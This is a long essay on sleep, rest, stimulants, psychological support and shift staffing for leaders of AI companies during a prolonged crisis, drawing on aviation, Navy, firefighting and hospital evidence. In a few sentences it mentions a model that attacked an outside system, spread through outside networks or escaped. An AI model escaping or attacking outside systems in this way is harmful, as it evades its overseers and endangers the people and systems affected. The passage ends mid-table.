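Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, blamed her work more directly than any of the other senior people who left or reduced their roles for health reasons in 2026. She said she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life. She felt guilty when she tried to rest while colleagues rushed to finish a model. She wanted a more predictable job with a narrower scope, but The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health* reports that OpenAI confirmed her return the day after she announced her departure. She will work there on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that the leading companies hire from the same small pool of researchers. An exhausted specialist who moves from one company to another may therefore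 face the same pressure again.

Fidji Simo's case is less clear. Simo ran much of OpenAI's business and has postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition that can cause palpitations, dizziness and fainting. Fortune (2026) reports that she had a relapse a few weeks before she joined the company, so the job did not cause it. But she told colleagues that she had postponed medical tests and new therapies throughout her time there to stay focused on work, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). In April she took what OpenAI expected to be several weeks of leave. In July she gave up her full-time role because recovery would take much longer than she had thought, she wrote in a post quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026). Earlier treatment might not have helped, but people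 often risk their health by putting off treatment, and nobody can predict when the effects will catch up with them.

Other departures are poor evidence about working conditions. Greg Yang, a co-founder of xAI, moved to an advisory role after a Lyme disease diagnosis. Wilkins reports in *Two OpenAI Execs, Including CEO of AGI, Going on Medical Leave* that OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, stepped down to recover from cancer.

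The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026), summarising a Business Insider article, reports that the people who leave tend to be one level below the chief executive. Tom Siebel of C3.ai is an exception. He stepped down as chief executive in 2025 because an autoimmune disease had affected his sight, and returned in May 2026. Chief executives may be unusually resilient, or may find illness harder to admit. The pattern could also be chance, because there are so few chief executives.

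### OpenAI's week off

Company-wide rest periods seem to be rare, but in summer 2025 OpenAI gave its staff a week off after many had been working up to 80 hours a week. Futurism, citing Wired, describes the break as an attempt to keep staff after Meta hired at least eight OpenAI researchers in a week. One of OpenAI's research leaders warned colleagues that Meta would use the break to press them into quick decisions while they were isolated from each other.

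The people with the most authority did not get the same rest. Firstpost reports that executives would keep working, and TechRepublic's *‘Not Sitting Idly By’* reports that leaders stayed on call. The break may have helped the researchers, but it doesn't show how a company could give rest to the people whose decisions nobody else can make.

### Tyre: find the best amount of rest in advance

In a 2021 essay on how people could prepare for crunch time, the AI safety researcher Eli Tyre expected ambitious people to make two mistakes about rest. The first is to keep working after each extra hour has begun to do harm. The second is to rest only enough to keep functioning, which is less than the amount that produces the most useful work overall. Tyre therefore suggested that people experiment now to find how much rest, and which kinds, work best for them.

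The essay also proposes that people practise spending without limit on their own productivity for a week or a month each year. Tyre's example is paying someone to always be nearby to talk through ideas. This would be extravagant in normal times but cheap in a crisis, and people would learn from the practice which purchases help.

Tyre thought people would also need to learn to face the stakes and stay steady enough to make hard decisions. Otherwise they might deceive themselves about the danger, or become frantic or depressed. Tyre did not know how to teach this but guessed that meditation might help.

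It is hard for a person to find their best amount of rest by experiment. Suppose their weekly output varies by about 20% around its average for reasons unrelated to rest. To detect a 5% difference between two schedules with reasonable confidence, they would need to try each for about 128 weeks, or five years in all. They could detect a 20% difference after about eight weeks on each. Such experiments can therefore rule out a bad schedule but cannot find the ideal one. They also need a better measure than how the person feels, which is a poor guide to performance after many short nights. A schedule that works in a calm month also may not work in a crisis, when the person is frightened.

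### Salamon: borrow only for short, well-understood emergencies

In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, Salamon (2022) discusses people who had put parts of their normal lives on hold because they regarded AI risk as an emergency. Skipping sleep, meals, exercise or time with friends gives people more time now but leaves them worse off later. Whether it makes sense depends first on the time-scale. Someone trying to get as much done as possible in the next five hours may do well to skip sleep, but someone with a year should probably sleep as usual tonight.

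How hard to work in an emergency also depends on whether the person knows what to do. A homeowner who will lose the house without the next mortgage payment might sensibly work long hours at a job that leaves them too tired to think, because they know money will solve the problem. Someone who does not understand a problem is more likely to need the general abilities that such work destroys, like curiosity and the ability to notice new things. Salamon thought nobody had a good understanding of how to make AI safe, and her conclusion depended more on this than on any forecast of when the danger would come. She therefore wanted people to keep their hobbies, friendships and plans for a family, though she called this last view perhaps the hardest of her opinions to justify.

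When Salamon wrote in 2022, she would not have been surprised if the period of greatest risk had been two years away or more than thirty. The time available now looks shorter, which strengthens the case for working harder now at the expense of later capacity. Her argument for protecting the ability to think when a situation is poorly understood has held up better, and it can justify different working hours for different people in the same crisis. Engineers replacing stolen passwords know what to do, so they can work longer hours even if they think somewhat less clearly. A safety lead who must work out why a model attacked an outside system doesn't yet know what to do and needs to stay clear-headed.

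The two essays mostly agree about sleep, but they value rest for different reasons. Tyre wants people to rest only as much as helps them get the most work done in the critical period. Salamon thinks a full life also builds trust, skill and honesty that people may need for problems they cannot yet foresee. That benefit takes months or years to appear, so it is a weak reason to keep up a hobby during a six-week emergency.

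### The case for sprinting

A sprint makes sense if early work is worth much more than later work. If Cotra's 12-month path to uncontrollable superintelligence is roughly right, a safety method that arrives in month 13 may be useless. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* quotes Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, describing the work as trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years". A person who expects the next two years to decide the outcome might rationally accept being exhausted in the year after.

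An AI company that rests while its rivals work could lose its lead to a less careful competitor, and with it any influence over how the technology develops. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. Some tasks also cannot wait, whatever competitors do. For example, if a model is spreading through outside networks, the one engineer who understands it cannot take the weekend off.

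These arguments are strongest when a task is urgent and nobody else can do it. The argument about rivals depends on longer hours producing more good work. There is no benefit in matching a competitor's hours if its staff are too tired to achieve anything in their last 20 hours a week. The argument also equates a company's speed with the hours its people work. A company can slow its training while its leaders work harder than ever, as OpenAI's probably did when they had to review each halted workload.

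Social pressure can also push people to work past the point where extra effort is useful. Greenberg suggests that people who admire hard work may compete over who can drive themselves hardest, and compares them to an athlete who always runs at full speed and gets injured. This is an opinion, but it gives a reason to doubt that people choose the hours that produce the most.

### What extra hours produce

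In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2015), the economist John Pencavel examined how working hours affected output in British munitions factories during the First World War. He used records of the weekly hours and output of workers, most of them women, who made parts for shells. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each additional hour produced less, and people who worked 70 hours made little more than those who worked 56.

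Pencavel's results are evidence against sprinting, but they do not establish a safe limit on working hours for AI leaders. Nobody assigned the hours at random, so long weeks may have differed from short ones in other ways. The work was also physical and repetitive, and a chief executive who spends part of a 70-hour week in conversation may tire more slowly. Unlike a machine operator, an executive can also be useful just by being available to answer questions.

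A tired leader can make a much more harmful error than a tired munitions worker, who might spoil one part. A leader who wrongly restarts a dangerous system could do more harm than months of good work could repair, so a leader's total useful output could start to fall at fewer hours than it did in the factories. Factory data can't be used to find that point because they measure production rather than decisions.

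Research on modern workers also finds diminishing returns, though not always large ones. Marion Collewet and Jan Sauermann (2017) studied a Dutch call centre with mostly part-time staff and found that a 1% increase in hours produced about 0.9% more answered calls. Call-centre work involves more thinking than turning shell parts, but its decisions are still small and routine.

Neither of these studies follows people through a long emergency. A 1980 report on construction by the Business Roundtable, an association of US chief executives, concluded that a crew working 60-hour weeks for more than about two months would finish later than if it had worked 40-hour weeks throughout. A 1992 review by H. Randolph Thomas criticised this kind of research for small samples and doubtful sources, so the two-month figure is only a rough guide.

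### Five days, six weeks and two years

Neither essay discusses these three lengths, so the table applies their principles to them.

| Length of crisis | Tyre | Salamon | Sprinting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days | Follow a schedule already tested under pressure, and spend money freely to save time | Borrow from leisure and perhaps sleep if the remedy is known; otherwise stay closer to normal | Work every possible hour and recover afterwards |
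| Six weeks | Keep the amount of rest that gives the most useful work over the whole period | Sleep normally, but postpone things that can wait six weeks | Keep up very long weeks until the danger passes |
| Two years | Treat days off and holidays as part of the work | Live a mostly normal life and keep building general abilities | Push hardest at the moments that will decide the outcome |

In an emergency lasting five days, the evidence supports working long hours but not cutting sleep drastically. A leader who gives up nearly everything except work, meals and seven hours' sleep can work about 15 hours a day, or 75 hours in all. Sleeping only four hours a night would add another 15 hours over the five days. That might be reasonable for an engineer with a clear, urgent task, but the experiment with Norwegian naval cadets suggests it is a worse choice for someone who has to foresee what could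 go wrong.

Deciding how hard to work is most difficult when a crisis is expected to last about six weeks. Suppose that longer hours raise a team's output by 20% in the first week, and that fatigue reduces this gain by five percentage points each week after that. The team's total gain peaks at half a normal week's work after four weeks, is slightly smaller after six and has disappeared after nine. If the crisis does end after six weeks, the longer hours have helped, because the team can then recover. If it lasts ten weeks, the team would have done more at its normal pace, even before counting any errors.

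At the start, leaders would not know which of these they faced. The OpenAI staff who answered the first alarm in July 2026 could not have known that it would take more than ten weeks for training to fully resume. A team that sprints should therefore set a date to return to sustainable hours, and extend the sprint only if it can name the task that will end the emergency. Still being in a crisis would not be a good enough reason, because the crisis could last two years.

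Sprinting continuously for two years is very hard to defend, because people recover from burnout so slowly. In a crisis that long, the best case for sprinting is in short pushes before a few decisive moments, such as choosing how much authority to give AI systems. But people can only push if they have rested in between, so staff who already work 80 hours in an ordinary week would have to start by working less.

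## Protecting the individual: sleep, drugs, training and psychological support

Researchers have tested ways to help people cope with sleep loss and stress, including sleep schedules, stimulants, training and counselling. These trials bear on the fifth premise of the argument, that preparation can reduce the damage at an acceptable cost. Most measured alertness or distress, and far fewer measured decisions.

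### A protected main sleep

In the fourteen-day experiment on short nights, only the people with eight hours in bed kept their attention steady, so the first priority is a main sleep period of about that length. People sleep for less time than they spend in bed. In *Limited Benefit of Sleep Extension on Cognitive Deficits During Total Sleep Deprivation*, Rabat, Arnal and colleagues (2019) recorded the sleep of 14 healthy men, who slept for 7.0 of the 8.2 hours they normally spent in bed. At that rate, a leader who goes to bed at midnight and gets up at six to read the overnight reports would sleep for about five hours.

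An organisation has to decide beforehand who may wake a leader and for what reasons. Otherwise, worried colleagues will each decide for themselves during the night. Someone on duty could hold the leader's phone and put through only the calls that meet agreed criteria. This works only if a deputy has the authority to act while the leader sleeps.

Recovery time depends on how the person lost sleep. In *Gambling when sleep deprived* (2012), volunteers who had been awake for about two days made normal choices in a gambling task after one night of recovery sleep. After one or two weeks of short nights, two or three full nights were not enough to restore attention. Nobody has measured recovery after months of short sleep. *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* cites evidence that people who have not fully recovered suffer more from the next period of short sleep, which matters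 when emergencies come one after another, as OpenAI's did in 2026. After a period of intense work, a week of full nights is safer than a weekend off.

### Extra sleep beforehand

Sleep banking, which means sleeping longer before a period of short nights, protects attention. In one experiment, volunteers spent either seven or ten hours a night in bed for a week, then three hours a night for another week. By the end, the ten-hour group had about 6 lapses on a vigilance test and the seven-hour group had about 12, according to *The Role of Sleep Banking in Reducing Cognitive and Motor Impairments*. The ten-hour group also recovered faster.

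It is less clear that banking sleep protects judgment. Rabat and colleagues gave their 14 men six nights with either 9.8 or 8.2 hours in bed, then kept them awake for 38 hours. A similar experiment found that the extra sleep roughly halved lapses of attention. But in Rabat's study, the men's ability to hold back responses and use working memory declined just as much after the longer nights as after the shorter ones. The group was small, and *Genetic Markers of Differential Vulnerability to Sleep Loss in Adults* reports that banking did help with some demanding decision tasks. The benefit may also come partly from making up for earlier sleep loss, since the comparison groups were sleeping only about seven hours.

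Banking sleep, which means sleeping extra in advance, requires about a week's notice, so it suits planned events such as a decision on restarting a training run. The only way to prepare for an unexpected alarm is to sleep enough in ordinary weeks.

### Naps

The best length for a nap depends on how soon the person has to work again. *Current sleep interventions for shift workers* favours 20 to 30 minutes, because people are less likely to enter deep sleep during a short nap, and suggests allowing another 15 minutes before returning to work.

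Studies of night work favour longer naps. In *The effect of a night shift nap on post-night shift performance*, volunteers worked simulated 12-hour night shifts with a two-hour nap, a 30-minute nap or none. With the two-hour nap, they were less tired and performed better in the first hours after the shift, and their sleep the next day did not suffer. *Quantity and quality of napping to mitigate fatigue and sleepiness among nurses* also recommends at least two hours. But longer or better naps did not make the nurses less tired when their break ended, probably because of sleep inertia.

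A leader with a meeting in an hour should take a short nap, while one facing a night on duty needs a nap of about two hours and some time to wake up fully. The best time for a daytime nap is early afternoon. *Effects of a Short Daytime Nap on the Cognitive Performance* found that afternoon naps improved performance, especially alertness, for up to two hours afterwards, though nearly all the evidence came from laboratories.

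A nap may also be better than coffee before a decision. *The Effect of Experimental Recuperative and Appetitive Post-lunch Nap Opportunities*, a study of highly trained athletes, suggests that naps help more than caffeine with tasks that require frequent decisions, while caffeine helps more with simple reactions. The athletes were making split-second choices, so this is only weak evidence about how someone would weigh a shutdown.

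A nap requires only a dark, quiet room near where people are working. Senior people should be seen using it, or their staff probably won't use it.

### Waking someone to decide

Sleep inertia usually lasts 15 to 30 minutes, although *Exercising Caution Upon Waking* cites studies in which performance took two hours to settle. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* describes an experiment in which junior officers woken early in the morning by a simulated crisis made markedly worse decisions than a group that had woken normally. The same paper found, however, that waking people at night did not make them more prone to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure they hear.

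*A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* (Kovac, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) recommends avoiding sleep inertia where possible, by giving critical tasks to someone who is already awake or by delaying them for 30 minutes. Where that is impossible, an organisation can make errors less likely with checklists, materials laid out before bed and a second person who checks each critical step. Of the methods that emergency workers use to wake themselves up, only caffeine before a nap and light after waking have objective support. There is no strong evidence for cold air, cold water or exercise. Few studies have tested whether any of these procedures prevents mistakes at work.

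The recommended delay would use up all of OpenAI's 30-minute limit for proving an alarm false. A company could instead let newly woken staff pause an activity immediately, but let it continue only if someone who has been awake for at least half an hour approves.

### Caffeine, modafinil and amphetamines

Stimulants reliably restore alertness. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven trials of caffeine in sleep-deprived people, nearly all of them military men. Caffeine improved vigilance by 0.73 standard deviations, about as much as Lim and Dinges found people lose after a night or two without sleep.

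The trials also found gains of 0.54 in complex thinking and 0.45 in military tasks, but these figures are less certain. The plausible range for complex thinking is 0.16 to 0.93, and some of the tests measured how quickly people answered rather than how well. Two of the seven trials appear to describe the same 20 men. In military tasks, caffeine mainly made people faster.

*Gambling when sleep deprived* tested judgment more directly. After 44 hours awake, 54 volunteers each took caffeine, modafinil (a drug for narcolepsy), dextroamphetamine or a placebo. All three drugs reduced sleepiness and improved vigilance, but none improved choices in the Iowa Gambling Task, the card test of learning from wins and losses.

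Other tests gave more encouraging results. Killgore, Kahn-Greene and colleagues (2009), in *Sustaining executive functions during sleep deprivation*, gave the same drugs to 54 adults, probably the same people, and found that each drug helped with at least one planning puzzle. Modafinil also made people less likely to keep following an old rule in a card-sorting test, which resembles the failure to adapt that Whitney and colleagues found in sleepless volunteers. MDedge's *Caffeine intake prevents risk taking* describes an experiment with 25 people in which caffeine seemed to prevent a jump in risk-taking after three nights awake. But Killgore's groups had only 12 to 16 people each, too few to establish which drug restores which ability or to rule out a modest benefit in the gambling task.

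A drug could do more harm than good if it restored a tired decision-maker's confidence but not their judgment. In a 1997 experiment by Baranski and Pigeau, sleep-deprived people on a placebo or amphetamine still judged their own performance well, while those on modafinil overestimated theirs, especially two to four hours after taking it. In *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* (Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2025), modafinil improved vigilance at 2 and 4 a.m. in 11 Belgian student pilots who stayed awake overnight. Their ratings of their own performance tracked their results weakly on the placebo, but did not on modafinil. *Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving* (2008) also reported possible overconfidence, among 16 people on short simulated drives. These studies are small, but all three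 suggest that modafinil may make people worse at judging their own performance.

At least for people who have missed a whole night's sleep, Baranski and Pigeau's placebo result also counts against the fourth premise, that people do not reliably notice the damage.

Stimulants may not help a leader who has slept. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested 40 people who were not sleep-deprived on packing problems much like those in Doroc and colleagues' experiment on stress. On modafinil, dextroamphetamine or methylphenidate (another stimulant), they put in more effort overall, but each move achieved less and their final answers were slightly worse. Those who worked most productively on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs.

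The drugs also make it harder to catch up on lost sleep. Caffeine taken within six hours of bedtime can disrupt sleep. The body needs 9 to 14 hours to clear half a dose of modafinil, and the student pilots reported rebound sleepiness afterwards. Modafinil can also cause headaches and nausea. *Sleep deprivation*, a 2026 review, warns that repeated doses may not prevent decline if sleep loss continues. Amphetamines raise heart rate and blood pressure and can be addictive.

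Several air forces allow modafinil when a pilot is already short of sleep and the mission cannot be postponed. A pilot who must stay awake to land has a better reason to take it than an executive deciding whether to resume training an AI model. Anyone who might use a prescription stimulant in a crisis should discuss it with a doctor well beforehand. Their employer should not supply the drug or expect them to take it, and colleagues should be cautious about relying on the person's confidence after they have taken it.

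### Training for pressure

In stress-exposure training, people learn how pressure affects them and how to cope with it, then practise their job under increasing stress. In *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (1996), Saunders, Driskell and colleagues pooled 37 studies of a closely related method, with 1,837 participants. The training reduced performance anxiety by roughly 1.2 standard deviations and improved performance by about 0.6, so people may feel much calmer without performing much better.

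It is less clear whether the benefit of stress training carries over to an unfamiliar crisis. In 2001, Driskell, Johnston and Salas reported in *Does Stress Training Generalize to Novel Settings?* that trained people kept an advantage when they faced a new source of stress or a new task. But they tested people on short laboratory tasks with correct answers. Even trained special operations soldiers did badly on a memory test during survival school.

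An AI company could rehearse a crisis with the people who would make the decisions, wake some of them at night and include an incident that its procedures don't cover. Otherwise leaders may learn to respond only to the emergencies they expect. Such exercises take months to design and take up senior people's time, but they can expose missing phone numbers and unclear authority.

Mindfulness training teaches people to notice when their attention has wandered and bring it back. Jha and colleagues studied US Marines preparing for deployment in *Examining the Protective Effects of Mindfulness Training on Working Memory Capacity and Affective Experience* (2010). Thirty-one took an eight-week course and 17 did not. Working memory declined in the untrained group and among trainees who practised little, but not among those who practised a lot. The researchers did not assign Marines to the course at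 random, and those who were coping well may have found it easier to practise.

A 2018 pilot trial with 61 US police officers found less stress and burnout after a mindfulness course, but the differences had disappeared three months later. The trial did not measure real decisions. Mindfulness is a reasonable choice for a leader who likes it and starts early. An organisation should not require people to practise during a crisis when they could be sleeping.

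### Why debriefing everyone is a mistake

After a shocking event, many employers have offered a single session of psychological debriefing, a form of counselling in which people recall what happened, express their feelings and hear that their reactions are normal. Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002), in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, reviewed 15 trials and found that a single session does not prevent PTSD or reduce distress. Symptoms were, if anything, slightly worse in people who were debriefed, by 0.11 standard deviations after one to four months and 0.26 after six to 13 months. In one trial, debriefed people had 2.5 times the odds of having PTSD a year later compared with those who were not debriefed. The reviewers concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop.

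Most of the trials had weak methods, so the lack of benefit is more certain than the harm. Other kinds of early help have not done better when given to everyone. Newswise's *Blanket support for trauma victims not best way to prevent PTSD* describes a later review of 11 studies with 941 people, including crash survivors and victims of armed robbery, in which no study favoured the treatment it tested.

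The people in these trials had mostly been through one terrible event, whereas AI leaders might face months of strain. Still, the trials give no reason to expect that a compulsory session would help those leaders. A factual review of what went wrong is different because it is meant to improve the next decision and can be done without making anyone relive their feelings.

Rose and colleagues suggest "screen and treat" instead, which means checking how people are doing and treating those whose symptoms persist. In a crisis lasting months, these checks would have to begin before it ended.

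Peer support, in which trained colleagues look out for people who are struggling, is a gentler alternative, but there is little evidence that it works. In 2010, the psychiatrist Neil Greenberg and colleagues reported that one such programme, trialled on 12 Royal Navy warships, had no significant effect on the crews' mental health. Peer support may help mainly by getting people to a clinician sooner.

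### The proposal for dedicated support in AI safety

In 2026, people working on AI safety proposed mental-health support designed for their field. Their ideas included a vetted network of therapists who understand the work, group therapy programmes, peer-support circles and training for managers.

*Knowing too much alone*, a post by a coach who works with people in the field, argues for therapists who already understand AI. Otherwise, a client frightened by a model's escape may spend most of a session explaining what an AI agent is, or be quickly reassured that someone must have it under control. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* describes a woman whose therapist treated her fear as irrational, which made her more anxious. The coach admits to having a professional interest in the question and to reasoning by analogy, mainly with climate anxiety, rather than from data.

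One objection is that the strain may come mainly from the long hours, competition and insecure jobs that many people in AI safety share with junior academics. If so, changing those conditions would help more than finding a specialist therapist. Supporters reply that academia has not solved this problem itself. Another objection is that therapists and coaches who know the field already exist, and at least one reports few enquiries. Support groups can be risky in a small community, because the people who hear someone's fears may also review their work or decide on their next grant.

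Secrecy is a stronger reason than technical vocabulary to make special arrangements for key decision-makers' therapy. A safety lead can tell any therapist about insomnia or a failing marriage, but may be forbidden to describe the decision that is keeping them awake. A company can include an independent clinician in its confidentiality agreements, and a government can obtain security clearance for one. Clearance can take months, so it has to be obtained before the crisis. Both should put in writing what the clinician may tell the employer, or the people who most need help may stay away. No trial has compared a cleared clinician with an ordinary one, so the argument for using one is based on common sense.

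### Family and physical security

No trials support providing help at home either, but it can remove practical obstacles to sleep. Someone who arrives home at 10 p.m. and still has to cook, find childcare for the morning and reassure a frightened partner will not be asleep by 11. An employer could arrange emergency childcare, meals and a driver so that the person doesn't have to drive while exhausted. It could also give families a contact who can tell them, without revealing secrets, when the person will be home.

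Threats against public-health officials during the pandemic suggest that people leading the response to an AI crisis could become targets. A security team can check their homes, limit the publication of their addresses and plan where their families would go. This costs far more than a quiet room, and visible guards may frighten some families further. Leaders should choose the arrangements with their families while there is still time to discuss them.

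### Ranking the measures

The table lists the measures with the best evidence of benefit first. Where the evidence is similar, cheaper and quicker measures come higher. The costs and times are rough estimates.

| Measure | Evidence | Cost | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected main sleep | Strong for attention, fairly good for judgment | Low in money, but needs a deputy | Days, once a deputy is ready |
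| Naps | Good for alertness, limited for decisions | Very low | A day |
| Caffeine | Good for alertness, mixed for judgment | Very low | None |
| Extra sleep beforehand | Good for attention, conflicting for other abilities | Low | About a week |
| Stress-exposure training | Moderate for trained tasks, unknown for real crises | Moderate | Months |
| Procedures for night waking | Good that the problem exists, little on the remedies | Low | Weeks |
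| Modafinil or amphetamines | Good for alertness, mixed for judgment, with risks | Low in money, but needs a doctor | Weeks |
| Mindfulness training | Weak | Low | About two months |
| Cleared clinician | Untested | Moderate | Months |
| Peer support | Little sign of benefit in one large trial | Low | Weeks |
| Family and physical security | Untested | Low to very high | Weeks to months |
| Compulsory single-session debriefing | Good evidence that it does not work | Low | Not worth preparing |

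An organisation should start with the measures that take longest to arrange, rather than follow the order of this ranking. A clinician's clearance and a realistic exercise take months, while a nap room can be set up on the first day of an emergency. A clinician is worth having despite the low ranking, because people who become seriously ill will need treatment whether or not it improves anyone's decisions.

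## Protecting the role: deputies, shifts, hour limits and rules for stepping aside

A leader can sleep for eight hours only if someone else can act during those hours, so most ways of protecting individuals depend on how the organisation staffs the role. Industries that run dangerous systems around the clock use rosters rather than relying on willpower, because effort cannot prevent lapses of attention in someone who badly needs sleep, and people who sleep too little are poor judges of their own decline. Deciding before an emergency who will go home also means that nobody has to admit weakness by leaving.

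### Shift teams during Apollo 13

On the evening of 13 April 1970, an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 as it carried three astronauts towards the Moon. In Houston, the flight director Gene Kranz and his team were near the end of their shift. They worked on the emergency for about an hour, then handed over to Glynn Lunney's team, which had to get the astronauts into the lunar module before the main cabin lost power.

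Kranz took his team out of the rotation to work out how to bring the spacecraft home with very little electricity and water. Three other teams took turns at the consoles. Kranz's team returned for re-entry, and the astronauts splashed down about 87 hours after the explosion.

Kranz handed over in one of the most dangerous hours of the mission to someone who had trained for the same job and knew the same spacecraft. His handover is evidence against the common objection that leaders cannot be replaced during a crisis. An AI company could also divide the work as NASA did, with one team answering alarms while another plans the restart.

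NASA could do this because it had trained four teams for a mission that needed them anyway. The emergency lasted less than four days, and some of the specialists still worked extremely long hours. The astronauts, who had no replacements, slept very little in a cold cabin. The rescue shows that a handover in mid-crisis is possible, but it might also have succeeded with a different staffing plan.

### Fixed periods in incident command

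US firefighting agencies developed the Incident Command System after disastrous wildfires in California in 1970. Leaders who use it divide an emergency into operational periods, often of 12 hours, and write a plan for each. When command changes hands, the outgoing commander briefs the new one, in person if possible, and everyone learns the exact time of the change. A deputy must be as qualified as the person they might replace.

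Guidelines for US wildfire crews call for one hour of rest for every two hours of work or travel, and a normal assignment lasts 14 days. A commander can let a shift run past 16 hours in a real emergency, but has to justify it in writing.

Operational periods could also help with decision inertia, because each new plan gives the team a deadline and a reason to revisit choices it has put off. A creeping crisis may have no obvious first day, so it may be unclear when to start them. An AI company could start them automatically once its key decision-makers had worked more than 60 hours a week for two weeks. The support for incident command comes from decades of use in fires and floods, without controlled comparisons against other systems.

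### Hour limits for pilots

In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Investigators concluded that fatigue had probably impaired the pilots but could not establish how much it had contributed to the crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration then tightened its pilot fatigue rules for passenger airlines, effective January 2014.

Pilots must have ten hours of rest before a duty period, with the chance to sleep for eight of them. A two-pilot crew can be on duty for 9 to 14 hours, depending on when they start and how many flights they make. The limit is 60 hours of flight duty in any seven days and 190 in any 28, an average of 47.5 hours a week, so pilots can work one 60-hour week but not four in a row.

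Each pilot must confirm before a flight that they are fit to fly, and if a pilot reports being too tired, the airline may not let them continue. On very long flights, airlines carry extra pilots and provide bunks. They can also replace some fixed limits with a fatigue risk management system, in which they collect data on sleep, schedules and errors and get the regulator to approve a different arrangement. Such a system might suit an AI company better than fixed limits, because nobody yet knows what its worst weeks will look like.

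The Federal Aviation Administration left cargo airlines out of its limits on pilots' hours because it judged that the expense would exceed the benefit. An AI company making the same calculation would be comparing the salaries of a few deputies with the harm that a mistaken restart could cause.

### The US Navy's collisions and its new watch schedules

Two US Navy destroyers collided with merchant ships in the summer of 2017, and 17 sailors died. One of them, the USS John S. McCain, was hit in the Singapore Strait at 5.24 a.m. on 21 August. Its crew thought they had lost steering, but they had unknowingly transferred control to another station. According to Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019), the sailor at the engine controls had not slept the night before, and 14 others on the bridge had averaged 4.9 hours of sleep. The captain and the second in command were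 among the tired, according to Seapower's *Fatigue at Sea*. Investigators also blamed confusing touchscreens, inadequate written procedures and poor training.

None of the USS Fitzgerald's top leaders was present when the ship collided with a container ship two months earlier, and the team on watch disregarded basic rules for tracking other ships, according to the Navy's summary in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also criticised the captain for not adding a more experienced officer to the watch, according to gCaptain's *NTSB Issues Safety Recommendations in USS Fitzgerald Collision Investigation*. When a leader goes off duty to sleep, the organisation has to leave someone on duty who can do the job.

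In November 2017 the Navy ordered its surface ships to adopt watch schedules that follow the body clock, so that sailors stand watch and sleep at the same times each day. It had recommended such schedules since 2013, but many ships still used rotating ones. The new policy also encouraged captains to ensure seven hours of sleep and to limit shifts to eight hours and workdays to 12. In 2019 Admiral William Moran, then the Navy's second most senior officer, told Congress that "anecdotal feedback" suggested crews did not always follow the new policy, Stars and Stripes reports.

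For *Navy Readiness* (2021), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officers who had recently been in charge of a watch at sea.

| Practice in the 2017 policy | Officers whose ship applied it |
|---|---|
| Watch schedules that follow the body clock | 84% |
| At least seven hours of sleep a day | 40% |
| No more than eight hours of continuous work | 18% |
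| No more than 12 hours of work a day | 12% |

Only 14% of the officers slept seven hours or more, and 67% slept five or less. These estimates come from 143 officers, fewer than half of those invited. But a Navy survey with more than 10,000 responses also found short sleep, with an average of 5.4 hours. A follow-up report, GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2023), gave a fleet average of 5.25 hours.

The Navy had changed its watch schedules to give sailors more time to sleep, but it had not cut enough of their other work, and maintenance, meetings and drills filled that time. About two-thirds of the officers in the auditors' 2020 survey said that work requirements were a moderate or great barrier to managing fatigue, while only about a quarter said the same of poor support from leaders. The share of required enlisted positions left empty had risen from 8% in 2016 to 15%. The Navy told Military Times,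 for *Watchdog surface fleet sailors still not getting enough sleep* (2023), that ships carried an average of 14 more sailors than in summer 2017, but sleep had hardly changed.

Officers put their watches first. About 94% had never missed one, but about a third sometimes or often failed to finish their other duties. An auditor who checked only whether someone was on the bridge would have missed the unfinished work.

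These figures partly answer the objection that leaders will ignore any rule about rest. Most ships adopted the schedule, which they could do with their existing crew, but they broke the limits that required more people or less work. Culture also matters. Stars and Stripes cites Army surveys in which only 26% of leaders encouraged their people to sleep enough. An AI company that gives its security lead the night off, but still expects board papers and press briefings the next morning, would repeat the Navy's mistake. It should measure how long people sleep and work, and decide which meetings to cancel.

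In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, the NTSB recommended a simpler minimum, which was to give naval crews the same rest as merchant sailors. The international standard for merchant sailors is at least ten hours of rest in any 24 and 77 in a week.

### Why shorter hospital shifts did not always reduce errors

Hospitals have tested shift limits more rigorously than any other employer. The table compares four trials with junior doctors in the United States.

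| Trial | Where | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landrigan and colleagues (2004) | Two adult intensive care units in Boston | Shifts of 24 hours or more, or about 16 hours at most | 36% more serious errors with the long shifts |
| FIRST: Bilimoria and colleagues (2016) | 117 surgical training programmes | Flexible or standard limits on shift length | Death or serious complications in 9.1% of patients under flexible limits and 9.0% under standard ones |
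| iCOMPARE: Silber and colleagues (2019) | 63 internal medicine programmes | Flexible or standard limits on shift length | Flexible limits no worse for deaths within 30 days, by the margin set in advance |
| ROSTERS: Landrigan and colleagues (2020) | Six children's intensive care units | Shifts of 24 hours or more, or 16 hours at most | 53% more serious errors with the short shifts |

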